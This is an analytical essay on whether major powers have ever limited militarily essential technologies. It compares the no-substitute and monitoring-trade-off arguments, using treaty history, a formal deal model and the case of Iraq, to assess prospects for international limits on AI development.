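# Do major powers ever limit a technology they regard as essential to their security, and what does that imply for AI arms control?

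## What counts as limiting an essential technology

Arms control is agreed or tacit restraint between states in developing, producing, holding, deploying, transferring or using a weapon. *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's study of how rivals design arms control agreements, counts about 225 of them since 1713, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. According to *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger 2003), modern efforts began with the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, turned to cutting armaments after the First World War and concentrated on nuclear weapons after the Second. Scholars still disagree about whether a major power has ever accepted a binding limit on a military technology that it believed it needed and could not replace.

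AI has made the question urgent. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AI approaches human-level generality. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) describes AI as increasingly hard to separate from economic competitiveness and military power. Many researchers nevertheless want governments to limit it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and proposals in those works include an international inspectorate and controls on the supply of advanced chips. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, but both powers are abandoning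 efforts to restrain AI's use in war, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

Sceptics think such proposals are naive. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Whether history supports the sceptics depends a good deal on how one defines "limit", "major power" and "essential". Writers who reach opposite conclusions often start from different definitions of these terms.

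### Where a limit can bite

The classic definition of arms control, proposed by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961, covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. It includes a telephone hotline between two capitals, although a hotline limits no weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses a narrower definition that follows a weapon's life from research to use on the battlefield.

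States can intervene as early as development, the research and engineering that turn an idea into a working weapon. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop germ weapons. A ban on testing allows research to continue but makes it harder to prove that a design works. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to explode nuclear devices only underground. Limits on production slow or halt manufacture. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries agreed not to start new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

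Limits on stockpiling apply to weapons that already exist. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, set a deadline of ten to fifteen years for destroying them. Limits on deployment let a state keep a weapon but not put it into position for use. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit but does not restrict missiles on the ground. Limits on transfer stop a weapon from spreading to others. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised not to help more states acquire the bomb. Finally, states can limit a weapon's use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned chemical and biological warfare but not possession of the weapons, and Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if any country broke it.

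A state usually gives up less by accepting a limit late in this sequence than an early one, because it keeps its designs, factories and trained people. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, add that development is harder for rivals to monitor than deployment, and that violations during development are harder to reverse. A state can match a rival's new deployments faster than it can start a research programme from nothing. Much of the disagreement about the historical record stems from this difference between limiting development and limiting deployment. Major powers have often capped what they deploy, while examples of their giving up development are few and contested.

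Limits also differ in depth, from abolishing a class of weapon to merely reducing its number. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook on verification from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a very light limit. An American–Russian treaty of 2002 capped deployed nuclear warheads at 1,700 to 2,200 a side, but it did not require either country to destroy any and had no provisions for checking. A cap does not restrain a state that was already planning to stay below it. States can also restrain themselves without signing a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre cite the two superpowers' restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, which rested on a tacit understanding.

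### Whose restraint, and over what

A major power is a state that relies mainly on its own forces for its security and not on a stronger protector. This definition excludes many apparent precedents. Japan and Canada have renounced nuclear weapons, but both live under American protection, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that such a guarantee gives a smaller state more security than its own weapons programme would. No stronger state can offer a major power the same guarantee. Limits that victors impose on defeated countries don't count either. Vaynman's count includes the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany in 1919, but Germany had just lost a war, so its submission is poor evidence of what an undefeated country will accept.

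Non-proliferation should also be treated separately, because it stops a technology from spreading to more states while the present holders keep it. Verifiable limits are monitored caps on developing a technology that bind the major powers themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors and nearly universal membership, but it requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons.

A technology is essential to a government if it believes that losing the technology while a rival kept it would seriously endanger its security. The definition mentions the rival because a government may dread being the only one without missiles and still prefer that neither side have them. If "essential" meant that a government would not give up the technology on any terms, then by definition no power could ever have limited an essential technology.

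A military substitute is another weapon or force that does the same job about as well or better. Whether something counts as a substitute therefore depends on the job. A hydrogen bomb can replace a germ weapon for threatening an enemy's cities, but not for secretly sabotaging its crops.

### Judging by what governments believed

Governments misjudge new weapons, so what they believe when they sign an agreement can differ sharply from what historians later conclude. Lamberth and Scharre collect examples from before 1914. The 1907 Hague Convention banned air attacks on "undefended" cities because the negotiators did not foresee how weak air defences would be against bombers. An 1899 declaration banned expanding bullets, which police forces now use routinely.

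A technology counts as essential here if the government thought it was essential when it agreed to the limit. A government that gave up a weapon it was afraid to lose made a real sacrifice, even if the weapon would later have failed. If it thought the weapon was worthless, it sacrificed nothing, even if engineers later found a decisive use for it.

Hindsight also biases the test. A ban that works keeps the weapon from maturing, and an immature weapon looks unimpressive, so almost any successful limit would seem to have covered something inessential.

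Emery-Xu and colleagues apply both standards. On germ weapons, they quote British analysts of the period who thought the weapons would add negligible deterrence to that of the megaton bomb. On missile defence, they quote a retrospective judgement that the systems would not have changed the strategic balance even without the 1972 treaty. That judgement may well be correct, but only evidence from the time can show whether officials shared it in 1972.

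What a government believed at the time can also be hard to establish. A navy and a finance ministry can value the same battleship very differently, and a leader who has decided to trade a weapon away has a strong incentive to call it expendable. Internal assessments, budgets and building plans from before the bargain are better evidence than speeches in favour of ratification.

### Watching, cheating and civilian uses

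Verification means judging whether a party is keeping an agreement, and monitoring supplies the information for that judgement. Monitoring is unilateral when a state watches its rival without the rival's help, by satellite, through spies or from open sources. Treaties call the technical part of this "national technical means". Monitoring is cooperative when the rival helps by declaring what it holds, admitting inspectors or accepting sensors on its territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles even provided for permanent monitoring at the gates of a missile factory.

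Verification need not be perfect. UNIDIR points out that even an incomplete system deters cheating to some degree, because a cheat can never be sure of escaping notice, and that states demand more certainty when a violation would be more dangerous. However, access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. A report by government experts for the United Nations (2007) calls for a balance between verification and the protection of military and commercial secrets.

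States' greatest fear about a failed agreement is breakout, in which one party leaves or breaks the agreement and builds the forbidden capability before the others can respond. The danger depends on how long that party needs to gain an advantage and how long the others need to notice and catch up. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators of the New START nuclear treaty, described such a race to a Senate committee shortly before the treaty expired in 2026. She warned that if Washington began to expand its deployed arsenal, Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

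A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so states want to limit the weapon without losing the civilian benefit. AI is an extreme case; Lamberth and Scharre liken it to electricity.

### The agreements in dispute

Most of the evidence comes from ten agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty had five main parties. The SALT, New START, missile-defence and intermediate-range missile agreements were between the United States and the Soviet Union or, later, Russia. The others are open to states generally.

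| Agreement | What it limited | Inspections | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 Washington Naval Treaty | Total tonnage and individual size of battleships and aircraft carriers | None | No; lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | None | Yes |
| 1967 Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit or on celestial bodies; military bases on celestial bodies | Right to visit installations on the Moon and other bodies; never used | Yes |
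| 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised holders | Yes, in states without nuclear weapons | Yes |
| 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | Development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons | None | Yes |
| 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nationwide defences against long-range missiles | None | No; the United States left in 2002 |
| 1972 SALT I interim agreement | Launchers for land-based and submarine-based long-range missiles | None | No; five-year term ended in 1977 |
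| 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Yes, until 2001 | No; ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew |
| 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Yes, including short-notice visits to suspect sites at a member's request | Yes |
| 2010 New START | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | Yes, until 2020 | No; expired on 5 February 2026 |

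The five agreements that have ended all covered battleships, missiles or missile defences, the forces in which major powers were actively competing. The pattern is suggestive, but it partly reflects how the agreements were written. SALT I and New START had fixed terms, while the missile-defence and intermediate-range treaties had none and ended because the United States withdrew.

Restraint can continue after a treaty ends. New START's verification had broken down before the treaty expired, and Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. According to Liang, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said six days after the expiry that Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits as long as the United States did. By then the limits were no longer legally binding and were at most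 a tacit understanding.

### Four answers

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the obstacle is monitoring. Rivals can agree when each can check the other without exposing its own forces, which is usually impossible. CNAS is more hopeful, arguing that restraint is the exception but that states have limited even effective weapons often enough to show which conditions favour agreement. A fourth school holds that treaties reflect what powerful states already want, so each power seeks limits where its rival is ahead and resists them where it leads.

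## The view that major powers limit only what they can replace

In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager searched the history of arms control for a model of how to govern advanced AI. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a military substitute. If they are right, past arms treaties offer little reassurance about AI, because none clearly required major powers to stop developing something they needed and could not replace.

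Other sceptics have gone further. Colin Gray, in *House of cards*, concluded that arms control has never worked because it cannot. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, wrote that arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of the powerful. The 2024 claim is only that major powers have not clearly accepted one particular kind of limit, though they do sign arms treaties and sometimes keep them.

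### What each qualifier excludes

The claim covers only major powers, so the largest group of apparent counterexamples, the many smaller countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, does not count against it. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons do not count against it either, because the United States, Russia and China never joined them.

The word "development" excludes treaties that only cap finished weapons, such as New START, which did not restrict work at the weapons laboratories. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and the 1972 limits on missile defence in the same group.

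The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also fits this view, because armies have plenty of other ways to disable enemy soldiers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of dangerous technology. However, the protocol bans only the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, so a state can develop them without breaking it.

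Weapons that governments expected to perform badly do not count as "powerful". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the superpowers had largely given up on weapons in space by the time they signed the 1967 treaty. They make a similar point about missile defence, which the United States stopped limiting once the technology began to look workable.

The last qualifier is the lack of a substitute. The main example given is germ weapons, which nuclear powers could renounce because they had hydrogen bombs. Trager had already applied this reasoning to chemical weapons too, arguing that some powerful countries thought them less effective than other weapons they owned.

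### Why a substitute would matter

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, small countries can rely on a kind of protection that is unavailable to major powers. If a small country armed itself instead, its neighbours would probably arm too, and it would end up no safer. A major power could rely only on a coalition of weaker states, and in their view major powers have never trusted such coalitions enough to give up a technology.

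Inspections also risk exposing secrets, and the risk is greater for software than for most hardware. Artillery shells still work after an inspector counts them, but a cyber weapon gets nearly all its value from secrecy, so declaring it to a rival makes it nearly useless.

The claim that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring is overstated. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Chemical Weapons Convention both opened major powers to foreign inspectors. The claim holds better for technologies whose value depends on concealment.

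They also worry that one successful violation could be final. Rivals usually cooperate through reciprocity. Each keeps the deal because it would lose the other's future cooperation by cheating. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) modelled this for two countries whose tariffs would otherwise be 100 per cent. In their model, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 per cent. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

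The exact figures depend on the inputs Downs and colleagues chose for their model, but the logic also applies to weapons. Advanced AI, like an atomic bomb in a world where no one else had one, might give a cheater so much power that its victim could never retaliate. Without a credible threat of punishment, reciprocity alone could not sustain any limit that a party was tempted to break.

Together, these arguments explain why a government accepts a limit more easily when it has a substitute. A government that gives up biological weapons but keeps hydrogen bombs can still deter a rival that secretly keeps its own biological weapons. It can therefore tolerate poor detection and does not have to open its laboratories in return for access to the rival's. A government with no substitute has to detect cheating early, which usually requires the intrusive access it fears.

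### Five tests for a verified limit

Emery-Xu and colleagues do not rule out a limit on an irreplaceable technology. They propose five things to examine in any plan for one.

Time to discovery, or how long a violation would go unnoticed, depends partly on how negotiators write the rule. A ban on all AI training above a set amount of computing power is easier to police than a rule that permits some purposes and forbids others, because inspectors only have to measure the computing power used, not judge its purpose. Violations of even a simple threshold can go undetected, since a violator can train a model more slowly on fewer chips or spread the work over several sites.

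*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around four months, and that the fastest schedule for one drawing a gigawatt of power is twelve months. Finke therefore recommends that a state leaving an AI agreement give four months' notice. But a state that already owned enough chips would not have to build first and could start a forbidden training run at once, so a cap on training that left large data centres in place would allow a much faster breakout.

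The other parties must also be able to disrupt the violator's programme before breakout, if necessary by conventional military force. If breakout took four months and discovery three, they would have one month to agree on a response and carry it out. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing a clause from the 1972 missile-defence treaty that forbade each side to hide its systems from the other's satellites. A similar clause could keep large data centres visible and vulnerable to attack.

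Governments will also consider where they would stand if the deal collapsed. A state that had dismantled its data centres, or moved them within a rival's reach, could end up worse off than if it had never signed. Each party therefore has a reason to keep as much computing capacity as the rules allow, which shortens the time any of them would need to break out of the deal.

The last test is whether countries can get from where they are now to an agreement. A limit reduces the leading country's advantage, so that country has the most to lose, and Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that anyone could offer a clear leader enough to compensate. Leading countries also overrate their leads. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, although Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, argued that it soon would. Agreement is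 therefore easiest while nobody knows who will win. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a gap that could look small or decisive depending on how fast the technology moves. But an early agreement requires governments to write rules for dangers they do not yet understand.

### What they would consider instead

The paper sorts ways of governing AI by who enforces the rules and whether they apply to development, spread or use. In its view, professional norms and national regulation would help restrain companies but would give way when a technology could shift the balance of power. That leaves four regimes that might restrain states' military programmes.

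| Regime | Who could build the most advanced AI | What others would have to watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation plus norms of use ("NPT+") | A small club of major powers | Chips and other inputs moving between countries | Members of the club may go on taking risks to outdo each other |
| Verifiable limits | Any state, up to an agreed cap | Computing inside every country, major powers included | Inspections may miss cheating or expose secrets, and one major power's refusal could sink the deal |
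| International monopoly | A single international body | Whether anyone else is gathering enough chips to compete | A state could capture the body, or the body could seize power itself |
| Hegemony | One state or company that outruns the rest | Nothing, since no agreement exists | Nobody can count on the winner's restraint |

Under NPT+, named after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a club of countries would keep the technology from spreading, agree on norms for their own use of it and compensate everyone else, perhaps with access to AI services but not the underlying models. Major powers like such arrangements because they preserve the existing ranking of countries. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did.

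Whether NPT+ would be enough depends on whether the incentive to take risks levels off. It did with nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little, and both could accept caps. If each advance in AI continues to bring a military advantage, the advanced states will keep racing, and a non-proliferation regime will only have reduced the number of states in the race. Hatz also raises a political objection, drawn from the nuclear record, that a club of advanced states divides the world into those that have the technology and those that do not.

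An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI work in one shared institution, as the failed Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 proposed for atomic energy. Inspectors would only have to check that no country had collected enough chips to build an advanced system alone, rather than examine what each country was training. The paper suggests placing the institution's facilities where any major power could destroy them, which would give each a crude off switch. It also describes as promising hardware that would run a large training job only when several governments supplied digital keys.

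A cap could even make matters worse. By keeping competitors close together, verifiable limits might maximise the number of states close to a breakthrough, each with a reason to cheat. Without a cap, one developer might get so far ahead that the others stopped competing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly would work best. They call NPT+ the most feasible regime and think that any other arrangement may have to build on it. For now, they recommend steps that would help in all three cases, such as tracking advanced chips.

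### Can anything refute the claim?

The claim is hard to test because armed forces that lose a weapon look for another way to do its job, and a historian can usually find one afterwards. If every successful limit then counts as proof that a substitute existed, no treaty could contradict the claim. The paper leaves unclear whether the substitute must exist before the limit is accepted. Its abstract refers to a "ready substitute", which suggests a weapon the power already has, but the paper elsewhere refers only to a substitute. If the substitute must be ready, a power that accepted a limit first and found a replacement years later would be a counterexample.

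Judging whether a weapon was replaceable, like judging whether it was essential, requires evidence from before the negotiations. Here the evidence needs to show which jobs a government gave the weapon and whether it expected any other weapon to do them. The British assessments of germ weapons meet that standard, but the evidence offered on missile defence does not, because it is a judgement made fifty years later.

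A convincing counterexample would be a case in which major powers agreed to stop or sharply restrict development of a weapon that they valued highly at the time and could not replace. The agreement would also have to change what they did. Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done from conditions when the treaty was signed or from the trend beforehand. For weapons, that would mean comparing the treaty's terms with earlier building and research plans.

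It is less clear how long a limit must last to count. Proponents of this view set no minimum, yet they treat the American departure from the missile-defence treaty as evidence for it. But a power that gave up an essential weapon for thirty years did limit it, even if it later changed its mind.

Even if no counterexample turns up, that is only limited evidence for the view. The paper does not list the technologies that were both powerful and irreplaceable, so it is unclear how many chances governments have had to limit one. Suppose there were five, and governments tried and failed to limit every one. If each attempt had a 45 per cent chance of success, five failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Twenty failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, because they would be that unlikely even if each attempt had only a 14 per cent chance of success. The real number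 of cases is probably small, and the attempts were hardly independent, since the same few governments made most of them.

Failed negotiations are also stronger evidence that a technology is hard to limit than the absence of a treaty alone. Serious negotiations over atomic energy failed, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed sweeping nuclear limits at Reykjavík in 1986 without reaching agreement. When no government ever proposed to limit a technology, the lack of a treaty might reflect the same difficulty or just indifference.

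Downs and colleagues give a reason to take the missing precedent seriously anyway. They compare treaties to the pieces a school orchestra chooses. An orchestra may make few mistakes because it is playing easy music. States likewise pick agreements they expect to keep, so a good record of complying with shallow limits is weak evidence of how they would behave under deep ones. By this reasoning, most of the roughly 225 agreements Vaynman counts could have succeeded without weakening the sceptics' case.

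However, Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the test of precedent unevenly. They count the lack of a precedent against verifiable limits, but still consider an international monopoly, whose only precedent in their own table of regimes is a plan that failed. Near the end, they acknowledge that "intelligent" technology has no precedent either, and that it might lead to new political structures.

### The naval treaty in the appendix

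As support, the authors attach what they call a full list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century. They say none of its 42 entries is a precedent for verifiable limits that would constrain the major powers. The list gives each treaty's name, year and verification arrangements, but not whether the treaty restricted development, how highly governments valued the weapon or whether they had a substitute, so it cannot establish the main claim.

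The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is listed with the words "No provision" under verification, but the paper's text never discusses it. Trager knew of the case, since a footnote in the 2022 article mentions it as an early attempt to limit arms in peacetime. The lack of inspections excludes the treaty from the class of *verified* limits, but the treaty still bears on the broader claim in the abstract, which does not mention verification. To answer the case on those terms, the paper would have to argue either that a halt to building battleships was not a limit on development or that the navies had something else as good, and it argues neither.

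The list has other gaps and errors. It omits the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936, which extended the system of naval limits, and the 1963 test ban, which is relevant to weapons development because it restricted how states could test new designs. It gives national technical means, such as satellites, as the verification for New START, although American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases until 2020. It gives the same means for the Biological Weapons Convention, although the paper's text says that the convention has no verification provisions. It also credits the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds major powers, with an "intrusive verification regime". This entry is consistent with the paper's summary of the list only if one accepts Trager's argument that chemical weapons had better alternatives.

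None of these slips produces a counterexample by itself, but they leave the claim resting on the authors' reading of three treaties, on germ weapons, space and missile defence. Each treaty fails more than one of the qualifiers, so the three cases cannot show which qualifier mattered. If a substitute helps mainly because it makes undetected cheating tolerable, then quick and safe detection should help in the same way, and major powers might limit even an irreplaceable weapon if they could monitor it without exposing their own forces.

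## The view that agreement depends on what can be monitored safely

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals could limit even very dangerous weapons if each could watch the other safely. They start by asking why rivals pay for an arms race. Weapons give a government bargaining power, but two rivals could in principle agree on the division of influence that the race would produce, and save the money. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2 per cent of everything it produced.

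Coe and Vaynman think rivals fail to agree on arms limits because the inspections that would prove compliance can also make a state less secure, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view because a state that is complying can prove it by letting its rival look.

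### The model

In the model, two states bargain over something both want. One can develop a new weapon. The other, the monitor, can respond with an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, all at some loss to itself. In each period the monitor either takes one of these steps or offers a division of what is at stake. If the arming state accepts the offer, it then decides whether to spend money on the weapon. The attempt may fail in any one period, and the monitor may not notice that it was made.

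Without a deal, the arming state works on the weapon and the monitor either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Under a deal, the arming state refrains and the monitor rewards it with a better share. If the monitor catches it cheating, the monitor ends the reward and both states act as they would have without a deal.

When the monitor relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible if

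δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. It is less than 1.
- λ is the chance that one period of work on the weapon succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects the work if it has not yet succeeded.
- k is the cost of one period of work.
- S is the surplus, the total value that the two states save by having a deal rather than the punishment that follows its collapse.
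- W is what the arming state can expect, over all future periods, once it has the weapon.
- V is what it can expect if the monitor catches and punishes it.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of working on it. The left side is what the arming state risks losing by cheating. The deal ends if the work succeeds, because the new weapon becomes public, or if the work fails and the monitor detects it. Either way, the arming state loses its reward, which can be at most S because the monitor would be better off without the deal if it had to give more.

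To illustrate the condition, let δ be 0.95 and k be 0.2. The disputed stake yields 1 per period, so it is worth 20 over all future periods. Suppose that a conflict would leave the monitor with 13 and the arming state with 3, destroying the other 4, so S is 4. Suppose also that the weapon would raise the arming state's expected payoff from 3 to 15, so W − V is 12. For simplicity, these values stay fixed while λ changes.

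If the work has a 0.1 chance of succeeding in each period, the temptation is 0.94 and the expected loss is 0.38 + 3.42τ, so a deal is possible if the monitor's chance of detecting the work is at least about 0.16. If the chance of success is 0.3, the temptation rises to 3.22, the expected loss is 1.14 + 2.66τ, and the monitor needs a detection chance of at least about 0.78. Tripling the chance of success in each period makes the required detection chance almost five times as high.

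Coe and Vaynman conclude from this condition that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the other side has none. They also conclude that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, which are not large physical objects and are hard to tell from civilian software.

An appendix to the paper extends the model to two states that can both arm, which is closer to a race between major powers. The savings from a deal must then outweigh both temptations together. Suppose each state expects 8 from a conflict and the full 20 if it alone gets the weapon, which leaves S and W − V unchanged. The required detection chance then rises from 0.16 to about 0.44 for the slower weapon, and even certain detection is not enough for the faster one. A deal between two such states can therefore be considerably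 harder than the one-sided condition implies.

### Letting inspectors in

If the monitoring state cannot see enough on its own, the arming state can help by admitting inspectors, declaring what it has or allowing flights over its territory. This makes detection more likely but may also help the monitoring state in a conflict. Inspectors can include spies who recruit agents, choose targets or help to organise a coup.

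Either side can also abandon the deal openly. The monitor can attack, using what its inspectors have learned, and the arming state can expel the inspectors and then start work on the weapon. In the model, a deal survives only if the value to the monitor of attacking plus the value to the arming state of expelling the inspectors is no more than the total value the two have to share. Coe and Vaynman call this the security requirement. It limits how open the arming state can safely be, while deterring cheating requires a minimum level of openness. If that minimum is above the limit, no inspection scheme will satisfy both states.

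In the example above, the monitor expects 13 from a conflict before it sends any inspectors. The table shows how much the inspectors' discoveries could raise that figure before the security requirement failed. The detection chances assume that monitoring reveals only whether the state is arming.

| Chance that one period of work succeeds | Detection chance needed | Highest value of conflict to the monitor that a deal can survive |
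|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 13.6 |
| 0.4 | Even certain detection is not enough | Below 13, so no deal is possible |

A faster weapon therefore requires closer inspection and also leaves less room for inspectors to learn anything else.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. To verify a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear bombs, inspectors need to visit a small number of large plants, which work slowly and are hard to disguise. If states could produce the material but not build it into bombs, inspectors might have to search many military bases for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

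Agreement also depends on what else inspectors would find. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has fewer secrets for inspectors to expose than one whose army runs the plants and protects the government from its own people. Coe and Vaynman use this risk of exposure to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to the bases would have helped the United States identify useful targets for a later attack.

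They suggest that a neutral inspectorate might ease the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. That works only if both sides trust it to report violations and to keep everything else from the rival. Better satellites could also make inspections unnecessary, but new sensors may expose more secrets as well as more violations. Vaynman explored this possibility in a later Belfer Center talk, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

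### Why this contradicts the no-substitute view

Coe and Vaynman conclude from their model that if monitoring exposes no other secrets, the two states can always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. They say this holds even if the weapon would be decisive, the arming state could build it quickly, and the monitor's response would be slow and ineffective. They reason that a monitor with perfect information would learn of any cheating immediately and respond just as it would have without a deal. Each side's military position would then be the same as if there had been no deal, and both would save the cost of competing until someone cheated.

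Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, by contrast, think the lack of a substitute is itself a serious obstacle. In the model, a substitute makes W − V smaller, so a deal needs less monitoring. But a deal can still work without a substitute if monitoring is good enough, even when W − V is very large.

Both views could still fit the historical record, because every irreplaceable weapon so far may also have been one that rivals could not monitor without exposing other secrets. The two views could be tested on weapons that governments could not replace but rivals could easily monitor, and the battleships of the 1920s are an obvious candidate.

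### What the result depends on

Coe and Vaynman's formal result is narrower than their verbal argument. Their proof assumes that both the cost of arming in one period and its chance of success are very small. They justify this by making the periods short, so that the monitor can react quickly. In the worked example, even guaranteed detection is not enough once the chance of success in a single period exceeds about 0.35.

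This is because a deal can give the arming state an opportunity it would not otherwise have. In the example, without a deal the monitor would start a conflict immediately, leaving the arming state with a payoff of 3. Under a deal the monitor holds back, so the arming state can make one attempt at a weapon worth 15 before anyone punishes it. If that attempt is likely enough to succeed, the prospect of being detected afterwards does not deter the state. Cheating on a perfectly monitored deal is therefore not always equivalent to having no deal.

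The key question is whether a state could finish the weapon before its rival could react. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask much the same question when they compare the time to discovery with the time to breakout. They fear technologies that give the victim no time to respond, which the proof does not cover.

The result also assumes that a deal does not weaken the monitor's ability to respond to cheating. In the model, if a deal collapses, both states return to the position they would have been in without one. But as Emery-Xu and colleagues warn, a state that has dismantled what it needs to compete can end up worse off than if it had never signed, even if it detects the cheating at once.

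The model also leaves out false alarms. Its monitor sometimes misses an arms programme but never detects one that does not exist. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because honest states would sometimes be punished. High rates are most likely for weapons that resemble civilian products.

The model also leaves out the losses from giving up a technology's civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the world wars could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, but their economies would have suffered.

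*When the world's at stake*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, applies the trade-off to AI. It warns that some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons, and that a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. In the model, a lasting monopoly corresponds to a very large W, which safe monitoring can offset only if neither side can win the monopoly before the other reacts.

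### Iraq, 1990–2003

The clearest failure that Coe and Vaynman study is the attempt to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had owned chemical and biological weapons and had come close to building a nuclear one. For the next twelve years, the United States tried to stop it from rearming with sanctions, air strikes and support for rebels. It then invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both countries would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed and the United States left it alone.

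American intelligence could not have supported such a deal without inspections. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders discovered the rest only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq also still had the scientists it needed to start again. By 2002 American analysts had so little direct evidence that they largely presumed the programmes were continuing, and Iraq's skill at concealment gave them a reason to discount the lack of proof.

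Sufficiently intrusive inspections of Iraq were technically possible. After the invasion, American-led investigators searched the country thoroughly, at a small fraction of the cost of the war. But Saddam had good reason to fear such inspections. The United States was helping his domestic enemies to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The same security office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes and protecting his life.

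There is fairly strong evidence that this fear affected Iraqi decisions. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at the palaces and at sites connected with the security office. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted thorough inspections if they had not exposed Saddam to his enemies, and that doing so would have prevented the war.

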